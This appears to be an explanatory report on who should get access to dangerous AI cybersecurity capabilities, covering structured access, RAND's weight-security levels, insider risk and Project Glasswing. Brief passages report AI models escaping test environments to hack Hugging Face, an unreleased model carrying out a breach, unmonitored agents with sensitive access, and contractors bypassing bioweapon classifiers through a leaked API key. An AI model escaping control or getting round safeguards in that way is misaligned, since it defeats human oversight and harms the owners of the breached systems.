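# Who should be allowed to work with dangerous AI capabilities: large technology firms, small vetted groups or credentialed researchers

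## What access means and who the candidates are

Some AI models can now find serious flaws in widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, its Claude Mythos Preview model has found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. In 2026 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their strongest cybersecurity models to users they had approved, and by late June the US government was approving customers too.

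Suppose such a model exists and nobody outside the company has used it yet. Ten thousand engineers at large technology firms want to run it on the products they maintain. Fifty specialists who have passed background investigations could work with it under close supervision, with everyone else excluded. An independent researcher with a long record of finding flaws and reporting them to the people who can fix them has also applied. Somebody has to decide whether to admit all, some or none of them.

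Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, criticize debates about releasing AI for conflating how capable a system may become with who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, the first question has been decided, but the question of who may use the model is still open.

### Hazardous capabilities and dual use

A hazardous capability is something an AI model can do that would materially help a person, or the model itself, to cause large-scale harm. The debate about access is mostly about people, but the definition includes the model itself to cover cases like the one reported in CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the closed environments where the company was testing them and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a major online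 repository of AI code.

Dangerous AI capabilities are dual use, which means they are useful for both protection and attack. An engineer who wants to fix a flaw has to find it first, and often has to show that an attack through it would succeed. OpenAI officials told reporters that GPT-6 had developed exploits, or working attacks, for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system. OpenAI says that the owners received reports of all of them and patched them. An intruder with the same exploits could have used them on any machine that still lacked the patches. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) concludes that safeguards have to stop the intruder without also stopping the engineer. As of June 2026, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for general release of a model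 like Mythos.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses an older case from biology as a comparison. Certain laboratories print DNA sequences to order. A customer can use the DNA for beneficial research or, in theory, to make a biological weapon, so the laboratory has to screen its orders. An AI model that gives good advice on which sequence to order, or what to do with it afterwards, would have the same two kinds of customer.

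Shevlane adds that software raises its own complication, since someone can take an AI system designed only for beneficial purposes and modify it to serve harmful ones. So exactly what the user gets matters as much as who the user is.

### Four levels of access

The most dangerous thing to hand over is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that is the model. Whoever copies the file can run the model without the developer's limits, retrain it and pass it on. Toh and Jain list what a company can do while it hosts a model on its own servers: watch how people use it, slow them down, cut them off, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, retire the model altogether. For a downloaded copy the company can do none of this. The model's trained refusals do not survive for long either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B,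 a model whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing. (Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the bill for a current frontier model would be different.)

Weights can also leak. Stability AI first offered its 2022 image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, as Irene Solaiman notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). When a developer keeps a hazardous model's weights private, the risks at this level of access come from its own engineers and anyone able to break into its systems.

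The next level of access is a reduced-safeguard model, which refuses fewer dangerous requests than the public version. OpenAI introduced one, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, it is less likely to refuse legitimate security work and can help work out what a compiled program does without the source code. The model stays on servers that the user does not control, so the developer can still keep logs and close the account.

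How much the developer can see of a model's use depends on the terms of access. Some OpenAI customers have "zero data retention", which limits what the company can review later. The News International's *OpenAI unveils restricted cybersecurity AI model after Anthropic Mythos* reports that users in the higher tiers may have to give this up, and that OpenAI has less direct visibility when they reach the model through another company's platform. With GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, OpenAI added more frequent automatic check-ins when a user asks for something high-risk. OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks, including those Astra does not refuse. If so, a specialized model can be more capable as well as less likely to refuse.

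Closing an account stops further requests, but the user still knows about any flaw they have found, keeps any exploit they have saved, and can pass on either.

A gated model with monitoring is less dangerous still. Gated release means that the developer or a government approves each user or organisation beforehand. Developers normally gate their reduced-safeguard models too, so the two levels overlap, but at this level the model keeps its usual refusals. Shevlane writes that hosting the model makes it possible to set different rules for different kinds of user and purpose, limit the number of queries, expel anyone who breaks the rules, and change the rules later if they work badly.

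"Monitored" can mean many things in practice. Under OpenAI's Daybreak partner programme, approved security firms run its cyber models against a client's systems, and the client receives the findings but never the model. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including identity checks, logging and an agreed scope for each test, but notes that no fixed set applies to every engagement. Monitoring also has drawbacks for the people being monitored. In the autumn OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue, its tier for defensive work, that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, and some feared they would be training their own competitor. An OpenAI safety lead later told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

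The least dangerous level of access is the public model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how this works for GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model of early 2026. The company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Automated classifiers monitor traffic for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. Members of the public can do ordinary programming and much defensive work, but they can also try to trick the model into complying with requests it would normally refuse. The developer can see requests and block accounts, but it usually can't reliably tell who the user is.

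### The people

The developer's own staff get access first, because they build and test the model, and some of them need access to the weights. They are the main source of insider risk, the chance that someone with legitimate access misuses the model, leaks it or lets others use it. Staff can also be denied access. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

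A partner firm is a company whose staff have gated access, usually to protect software or infrastructure the company runs. Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the launch partners of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos Preview. Such firms employ tens of thousands of people or more, and a partner list does not show how many of them can log in.

Contractors work on other people's systems for a fee. OpenAI lists sixteen companies as Daybreak partners, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG and the security consultancy NCC Group. A consultant at one of them may see weaknesses in many clients' systems in a year.

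President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

Academic and independent researchers usually have no product of their own to defend. They look for flaws in other people's software or study the AI model itself. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of his work on structured access, Shevlane suggests giving them special logins with deeper access to a model than commercial customers get.

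Outside evaluators test whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards hold. Toh and Jain treat auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) as an access class that spans their upper tiers. This makes sense because evaluators cannot check a restricted version without access to it. Embedded evaluators work inside the AI company and are meant to have close to the same access as an employee.

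These groups overlap, and the overlap matters most for large firms and credentialed researchers, which people tend to set against each other. A credentialed researcher is someone a developer admits on evidence of identity, competence, affiliation or past work, whoever employs them, so a security researcher at Google can belong to both groups. Alex Stamos, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), is a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, the chief product officer of a small AI security company and a former chief security officer of Facebook.

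Choosing between the two groups therefore means choosing whether access depends on a person's employer or on their own record. If it depends on the employer, a new hire at a partner firm may get in with no record, and an expert who resigns loses access the same afternoon. Under a system based on personal records, the expert keeps access after resigning, but somebody has to vet each applicant first, with anything from an identity check to a full background investigation. A small cleared group, in which only a few dozen to a few hundred named people may work with the capability, could draw its members from any of the groups above. It differs from them in its size and in how thoroughly its members are checked.

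### Where restricted release came from

The practice of withholding language models on safety grounds dates back to at least 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to generate misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam and phishing. The company published a much smaller model and promised to revisit the decision.

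OpenAI then began what became known as a staged release, described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It published a version with 124 million parameters (the learned numbers) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, it provided credentialed access on a very small scale by sharing the larger versions with outside institutions for research, under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. The paper names four such partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute.

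It is hard to show that the delay prevented anything. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although the Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. Students had meanwhile replicated the model. One at the Technical University of Munich decided against publishing his version, but a group at Brown University published a similar model. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane argues that staged release depends on coordination among all the labs able to build the same thing. That difficulty remains, since Anthropic expected in June 2026 that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months.

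With GPT-3, the successor model, OpenAI kept the weights and let approved users send text to the model over the internet and get text back. Shevlane named this arrangement "structured access" in a 2022 chapter and supplied the theory for it. A model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy, and a tool. Releasing only part of the information will not permit the good uses while ruling out the bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could do nothing with the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which made it fully usable.

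Structured access lets people use the tool without possessing the information. It requires use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls. GPT-2's release does not meet this definition. Shevlane classes it as selective disclosure because anyone with a copy of the model could do as they liked with it.

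Shevlane responds to the objection that this arrangement concentrates power in the hands of AI developers. He argues that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say over how others do. Sharing that say more widely would require some authority above the developer, such as government standards or an independent body. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already outlined such a body, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing theirs after an unflattering finding. Shevlane's answer defends restricted access fairly well, but it concedes the critics' point about developers' power. In 2026 developers chose their own users, and from June the US government also took part in choosing them.

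### Events of 2026

- **5 February:** OpenAI starts a verification programme for people who defend software, which it describes in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).
- **7 April:** Anthropic gives a group of large technology and security firms access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, as Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune.
- **Mid-April:** OpenAI widens its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*.
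- **2 June:** Anthropic extends Project Glasswing from roughly 50 partners to about 150 more.
- **2 June:** President Trump signs the executive order on frontier models, which provides for joint selection of "trusted partners"; The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes the muddle over that programme.
- **12 June:** A US export directive bars all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disables both models for every customer, as it explains in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
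- **26 June:** OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 government-approved customers, and Anthropic may again offer Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.
- **Summer:** OpenAI's models break out of a test environment and into Hugging Face.
- **10 August:** OpenAI expands the Daybreak partner programme and names sixteen companies.
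- **5 November:** OpenAI announces GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for offensive testing.

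## The case for a small cleared group

Someone who would admit the fifty specialists and turn away the ten thousand engineers could argue like this:

1. Each person with access to a dangerous capability adds a way for it to escape, whether through theft, blackmail or carelessness.
2. Nobody can undo a leak of model weights.
3. Few people need the most dangerous level of access to do useful work.
4. So developers should keep that level for a small, named, vetted group and apply need-to-know, the rule that even a vetted person gets only the access their task requires.

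Hardly anyone defends the full case for a small cleared group. The most detailed security proposals limit how many people can access the weights but let the public keep using the model. Developers restrict their own staff's access, though Anthropic's employees heavily use a model the company does not plan to release. A 2023 proposal for a single world laboratory, which nobody has built, comes closest to the full argument.

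### Why the argument is strongest for model weights

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people. In a comment to the US Department of Commerce, MIRI (2024) argued that releasing weights is irreversible, because anyone can then use them, however malicious or careless. MIRI thinks there is probably no way to regain control without safeguards like those researchers have proposed, such as models that run only on particular hardware or that resist retraining. It also argued that weights are safer in fewer places, because each place can be better protected, fewer people can share the file, and thieves have fewer opportunities.

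MIRI was thinking partly of models on consumer devices, so it compares a handful of data centres with millions of phones. This comparison is not enough evidence for clearing fifty people rather than five thousand inside one company.

The fullest attempt to supply it is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and 6 government information-security specialists. The report explains that a thief would want the file because it lets them run the model without paying to train it. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

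RAND also gives the best reason to believe that few people need this access. A company uses its model's weights constantly, but most uses don't require anyone to read them. Customers send text and get text back, and even researchers who retrain the model can often do so through an interface that accepts training signals without revealing the weights.

Restricting who may use a model does not protect its weights from theft. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is available by invitation only, but according to the blog rud.is (2026), it has the same weights as Fable 5, the general-release model, and the two differ in how much their classifiers block. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have the restricted model too, so the people who guard those weights belong in the cleared group even if they never use Mythos 5.

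The same blog's author offers the opinion that GLM 5.3, whose weights are freely available, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a locked room in San Francisco protects very little. Even if it is wrong, the protection lasts only until another developer publishes an equivalent, and Anthropic itself expects its rivals to catch up soon. A small group can give defenders time to patch their software, but it can't keep the capability scarce for good.

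### RAND's five security levels

RAND's authors rank the security of an AI system by the attackers it could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations with ample resources, disgruntled employees |
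| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state cyber institutions |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND's requirements do not cover insiders until SL3, although it warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. One possible reason is that the experts gave an ordinary professional hacker a 20 per cent chance or less of succeeding by bribing an employee or otherwise winning their cooperation. They put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent for attackers in the class of a cybercrime syndicate and above 80 per cent for the most capable states. Their estimates for extortion were the same.

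These estimates are rounded averages of expert opinion about one arbitrary attacker and one arbitrary target. Most of the 32 experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and only two specialized in insider threats. The estimates are a good reason to worry about insiders, but a much weaker basis for choosing how many to have.

At SL3, RAND would let no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights, through an interface that limits how much data comes out. No more than 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may copy them. Nobody holds permanent permission, and no outside service has access. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they happen. The company logs these actions and has people check a sample of them.

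The company also runs background checks on every employee and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It trains staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking material, in which people had noticed something wrong before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases.

For the group that can run its own code, headcount matters in a mechanical way. RAND suggests that each researcher could get a monthly allowance of one gigabyte of output. The time needed to smuggle out a model is then its size divided by the number of accounts times the allowance:

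time = size of the weights ÷ (accounts × monthly allowance)

At one gigabyte a month per account, one dishonest researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy a 1,000-gigabyte model. An attacker with fifty accounts would need 20 months. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might also be dangerous, and advises planning as if the file were a tenth of its real size or less. At a tenth of the size, fifty accounts would need two months. RAND therefore wants a hard limit on the number of accounts with an allowance, and gives fifty as an example.

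By the same formula, however, a company can slow the thief just as much by cutting the allowance to a tenth as by cutting the number of accounts to a tenth. RAND's experts disagreed over a similar choice. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts the number of authorised people drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND itself holds that tighter interfaces can considerably ease the conflict between security and productivity, but a RAND newsletter also lists reducing the number of authorised people among the steps that AI companies can take right away.

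The higher levels are much more demanding. At SL4, the weights sit in a physically separate setup that even two people together cannot enter without further approval. People with direct access go through a programme comparable to the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. At SL5, nobody interacts with the system alone, however trusted they are, and protection matches that for top-secret intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* made a first attempt to turn the level into a standard for data centres.

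In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 already rules that out.

### How a company restricts its own staff

A company can separately control access to model weights, models with reduced safeguards, and unreleased models. A biologist who tests whether a model will help with a dangerous pathogen needs a version that refuses less, but does not need the weights. A programmer might work with an unreleased model without needing its weights or reduced safeguards.

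Anthropic's page of updates to its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 for protecting model weights. Under the plan, an engineer who needed access would confirm the request with a hardware security device, justify it and get an employee's approval. The engineer would then receive only the permissions the job required, for a limited time. Researchers would get tools that do not give them direct access to the weights. Staff would hold different levels of clearance, and the company would divide sensitive material into compartments so that one compromised account exposed only part of it. The company would also plant fake weights to catch anyone searching for the real ones.

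The plan has a different test for reduced safeguards, under which Anthropic would judge a partner's overall trustworthiness and whether its intended use was beneficial. Rules like these depend on the software that enforces them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that lets a program call a model. For about two weeks in 2026, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Nobody took any weights, but the contractors had used models outside their assigned work, which need-to-know rules are meant to prevent.

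Limits on internal deployment can be quite loose. In August 2026 Anthropic described two unreleased models in a risk report. It did not expect to deploy Model 1 widely even among its own staff, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* in the newsletter thezvi. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not plan to release Model 2 either, although the model appears to be more powerful than Mythos.

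A model restricted to internal use can still have many users. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's employees use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. The claim that few people need the most dangerous access holds up well for the weights, which most staff never have to read, but badly for the most capable model, which is useful to almost anyone who writes code. If Anthropic kept Model 2 to fifty people, it would give up much of the benefit of having built it.

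Some of the users are AI agents. The risk report, in thezvi's account, also covers an episode in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. SiliconANGLE adds that an unreleased model carried out one of the breaches that Anthropic had disclosed earlier. A list of fifty names doesn't restrict an agent that runs under one of them, but expiring permissions, logs and narrow interfaces can apply to agents as well as employees. At SL4, RAND would have the company test its secured setup by running software inside it that keeps trying to copy itself out.

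### What the developers have committed to

Anthropic's policies show how much a security standard can leave out. A 2024 primer on such policies from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, quotes the company's standard for its third AI safety level, ASL-3. Under that standard, non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights, and states should be unable to steal them without significant expense.

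In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from this standard. The footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, so the change also excluded skilled employees acting alone. RAND's SL3, by contrast, treats the disgruntled employee as one of the main attackers to stop. Anthropic's exclusion applied at least until February 2026, when the company rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

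The exclusion may be the best argument for a small group. A company that does not claim its security would stop a skilled insider has to rely on having few insiders and choosing them well. It could also strengthen its security until the claim was true, but RAND's list for SL3 gives an idea of how much work that would take.

The early commitments of OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited what each company could do with a model more than which employees could access it. According to the Carnegie Endowment's description of the versions in force in mid-2024, OpenAI had to protect the weights of any model with "high" capability in a tracked risk category and stop developing any model that reached "critical". Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or add further protocols, if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It would choose the safeguards for each capability level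 case by case. RAND observed in the same year that frameworks of this kind had not yet set out concrete security plans. OpenAI has since replaced its version.

In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its own staff's work on Astra, then unreleased, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level of cybersecurity risk. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Because the condition was how secure the work was, a large project that met the new controls could presumably continue. The pause is therefore more an example of delaying work until it is safe, which is closely related to need-to-know, than of limiting work to a small cleared group.

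### One laboratory for the world

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and it would operate under very tight security. Its member states would support it collectively, share the benefits and impose a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else.

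Some of the security arguments support a single intergovernmental laboratory. If weights are safer in fewer places, they are safest in one, and such a laboratory would have the help from security agencies that RAND thinks SL5 requires. The moratorium is also the only proposal here that answers the complaint about GLM 5.3, that restricting a capability achieves little if a competitor will soon publish it. MAGIC would stop the competitor from building it.

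That answer depends on the moratorium working, so states would have to agree to it and detect anyone who cheated. A single laboratory would also need a large staff to build frontier models, so it would not be a small group, and it would face the same decisions about weights, reduced-safeguard models and internal use that Anthropic faces now. It would have to make them while every hostile intelligence service targeted that one laboratory.

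### Three tiers of access

Toh and Jain, whose distinction between how capable a system is and who may have it came up earlier, propose a scale in place of a single locked room. Access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, acts more independently and enters fields where mistakes do more harm. It can widen as the system proves safer. They divide systems into three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** is open to everyone, including anonymous users, and deliberately limited in what it can do.
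- **AI for Exploration** serves research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** is for vetted organisations and purposes, with full logging and no public weights.

A regulator would rate each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of its field, and a combined measure of intended use and demonstrated safety, and the highest rating would decide the tier. A model with middling test scores would still go to the top tier if it could act for long periods with delegated authority, because its lower ratings could not offset its autonomy rating. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set and enforce the tiers.

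They also put the idea into a formula. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously). Let R be the expected harm, which depends on the system's capability C, its autonomy A, its field D and the strength of control K. Control weakens as access widens. The regulator chooses the most harm it will tolerate, R_max, and permits the widest access that stays within it:

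permitted access = the largest X for which R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max

As an AI system's capabilities become more dangerous, the risk rises, and access has to narrow until controls are strong enough to compensate. This is a clear reason to restrict dangerous systems more than harmless ones, provided one accepts that wider access means weaker control.

However, the formula does not help us choose between the fifty specialists and the ten thousand engineers. X combines how many people have access with the terms on which they have it, and it would be well below 1 for both groups. Toh and Jain give no numbers that would distinguish them. Their top tier admits organisations, and they list defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure as its uses, so a bank with a very large security department could qualify. Their paper supports narrowing access as danger rises, but not to a few dozen people,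 and they concede that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands.

### Walls between researchers

The main objection to need-to-know is that it makes people worse at judging the risks. Suppose only twenty employees may see how a model behaves with its safeguards off. One of them believes it is deceiving its testers, and another thinks the test was badly designed. Colleagues outside the group can't examine the transcripts or repeat the test, and if one of them saw the same behaviour in an earlier model, nobody will think to ask. Management has to choose between the two opinions. People outside the company may never learn of the disagreement, so they have less evidence for judging the company's published case that the model is safe.

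Supporters can reply that only the top level of access needs to be limited to a small group. Twenty people could have permission to copy the weights while hundreds use the model, compare results and argue about them. RAND's SL3 works roughly this way, since its caps apply to the weights. The reply seems right for most testing, which involves giving a model tasks and studying what it does. In the example above, the company could let far more than twenty people read the transcripts without giving any of them access to the weights.

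The argument is less convincing for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability and debugging gives full access to the weights, which would break the SL3 rules. The researchers would need new tools or one of the fifty places on the isolated network. RAND considers that network promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but expensive and hard to expand. Even if only the weights were restricted, the rules would still hinder some of the people best placed to notice that a model was dangerous.

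MIRI wants dangerous weights kept private, but it acknowledges that open access lets many more outside researchers study how models work and help reduce the risks. It counted this benefit in favour of making the models of 2024 more open, and it called for investment in ways to continue the research on later models without direct access to the weights.

The reply also assumes that the secret is a file. A later RAND report covers algorithmic insights, which are discoveries about how to build and train models well. These are harder to keep in one place than weights because they are spread through code, documents and people's memories, and they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND thinks companies can reduce the risk substantially with practical steps, and that many frontier developers may already take the simpler ones. But a company that is serious about protecting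 these insights has to decide which of its researchers may discuss their work with each other, and the advice to restrict only the top level of access doesn't help with that decision.

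## The case for giving large technology firms access first

The main reason to give large technology firms access first is that they can fix the flaws they find in their own products. If a small vetted group found a serious flaw in Windows, its members would have to report it to Microsoft and wait, because only Microsoft can change the code, check that the change breaks nothing and send it to people's computers. The same is true of Apple with the iPhone and Cisco with its routers.

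A few large firms maintain software that billions of people use, so improving its code protects many people who will never use the model. Attackers will probably have similar tools before long, so on this argument the model should go first to whoever can fix the most before then. Someone who accepts this can still want small firms and independent researchers to have access later, as Anthropic does.

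The case for giving large firms access first applies less well to open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. An outsider can write a fix, but the maintainers decide whether to accept it, and then every company that built the code into a product has to update that product. Large firms depend on this code and can pay people to work on it, but no single firm can ship the fix to everyone.

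### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put the argument into practice on 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Most are large technology firms, but one is a bank and one is a nonprofit. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could scan both their own code and open-source code.

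The partners were to use Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their most important systems. Anthropic expected them to search their own code, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks and run penetration tests (simulated attacks).

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

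One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another early find was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers had patched both before Anthropic described them.

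Anthropic reported in an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic said progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depended on how quickly they could verify, report and patch them.

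The June expansion brought in about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not name the organisations, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* identifies two from its own sources, the security and data companies Netskope and Rubrik. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

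On 21 August Anthropic extended the programme again, this time by offering Claude Mythos 5 through security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user prompt the model directly. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert cannot ask for an exploit. Business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans their code and suggests fixes for a person to approve, and Anthropic's partners would build the model into their own security products. A new fund offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

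Anthropic's Glasswing announcements give the number of member organisations but not the number of employees with access. In October, the company moved Glasswing members into the top tier of its verification programme, which is limited to 25 approved users per organisation (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). If all 200 or so members moved across with one account each, at most about 5,000 people would have access. The number could be much lower, or somewhat higher if large companies hold several accounts. The limit also doesn't stop people from getting in without approval, as the contractors with the API key did.

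### Found and fixed

No public total exists for patches to the partners' own code, where the argument predicts the best results. At launch, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the vulnerabilities fixed, as far as it could disclose them. In May it said that publishing full details of the partners' findings would still put users at risk.

The indirect evidence is fairly good. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of high- and critical-severity flaws publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and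 262 per cent above it in May.

The best support for the claim that code owners fix vulnerabilities fastest comes from a different model, Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Security customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after the product launched. Anthropic thinks this went faster than its open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code. However, Opus 4.7 was generally available, so these customers didn't need exclusive access.

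The open-source figures are public and much less encouraging. Anthropic scans widely used projects itself and tracks the results on a dashboard, last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security news, quoted the dashboard on 23 May.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
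| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Most of the candidate flaws are awaiting human review. Outside security firms have to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 per cent as real. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check. The maintainers then have to design a fix, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

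Between May and November, Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and its count of patched flaws by about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The backlog may be a little smaller than these counts suggest, because maintainers sometimes patch flaws without announcing it and Anthropic may miss those fixes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the company lowered its November totals for reported flaws after finding many duplicates.

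Outsiders have found other problems with the numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its more detailed ledger nearly five months into the project. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity writes for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, so he isn't a disinterested party. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain.

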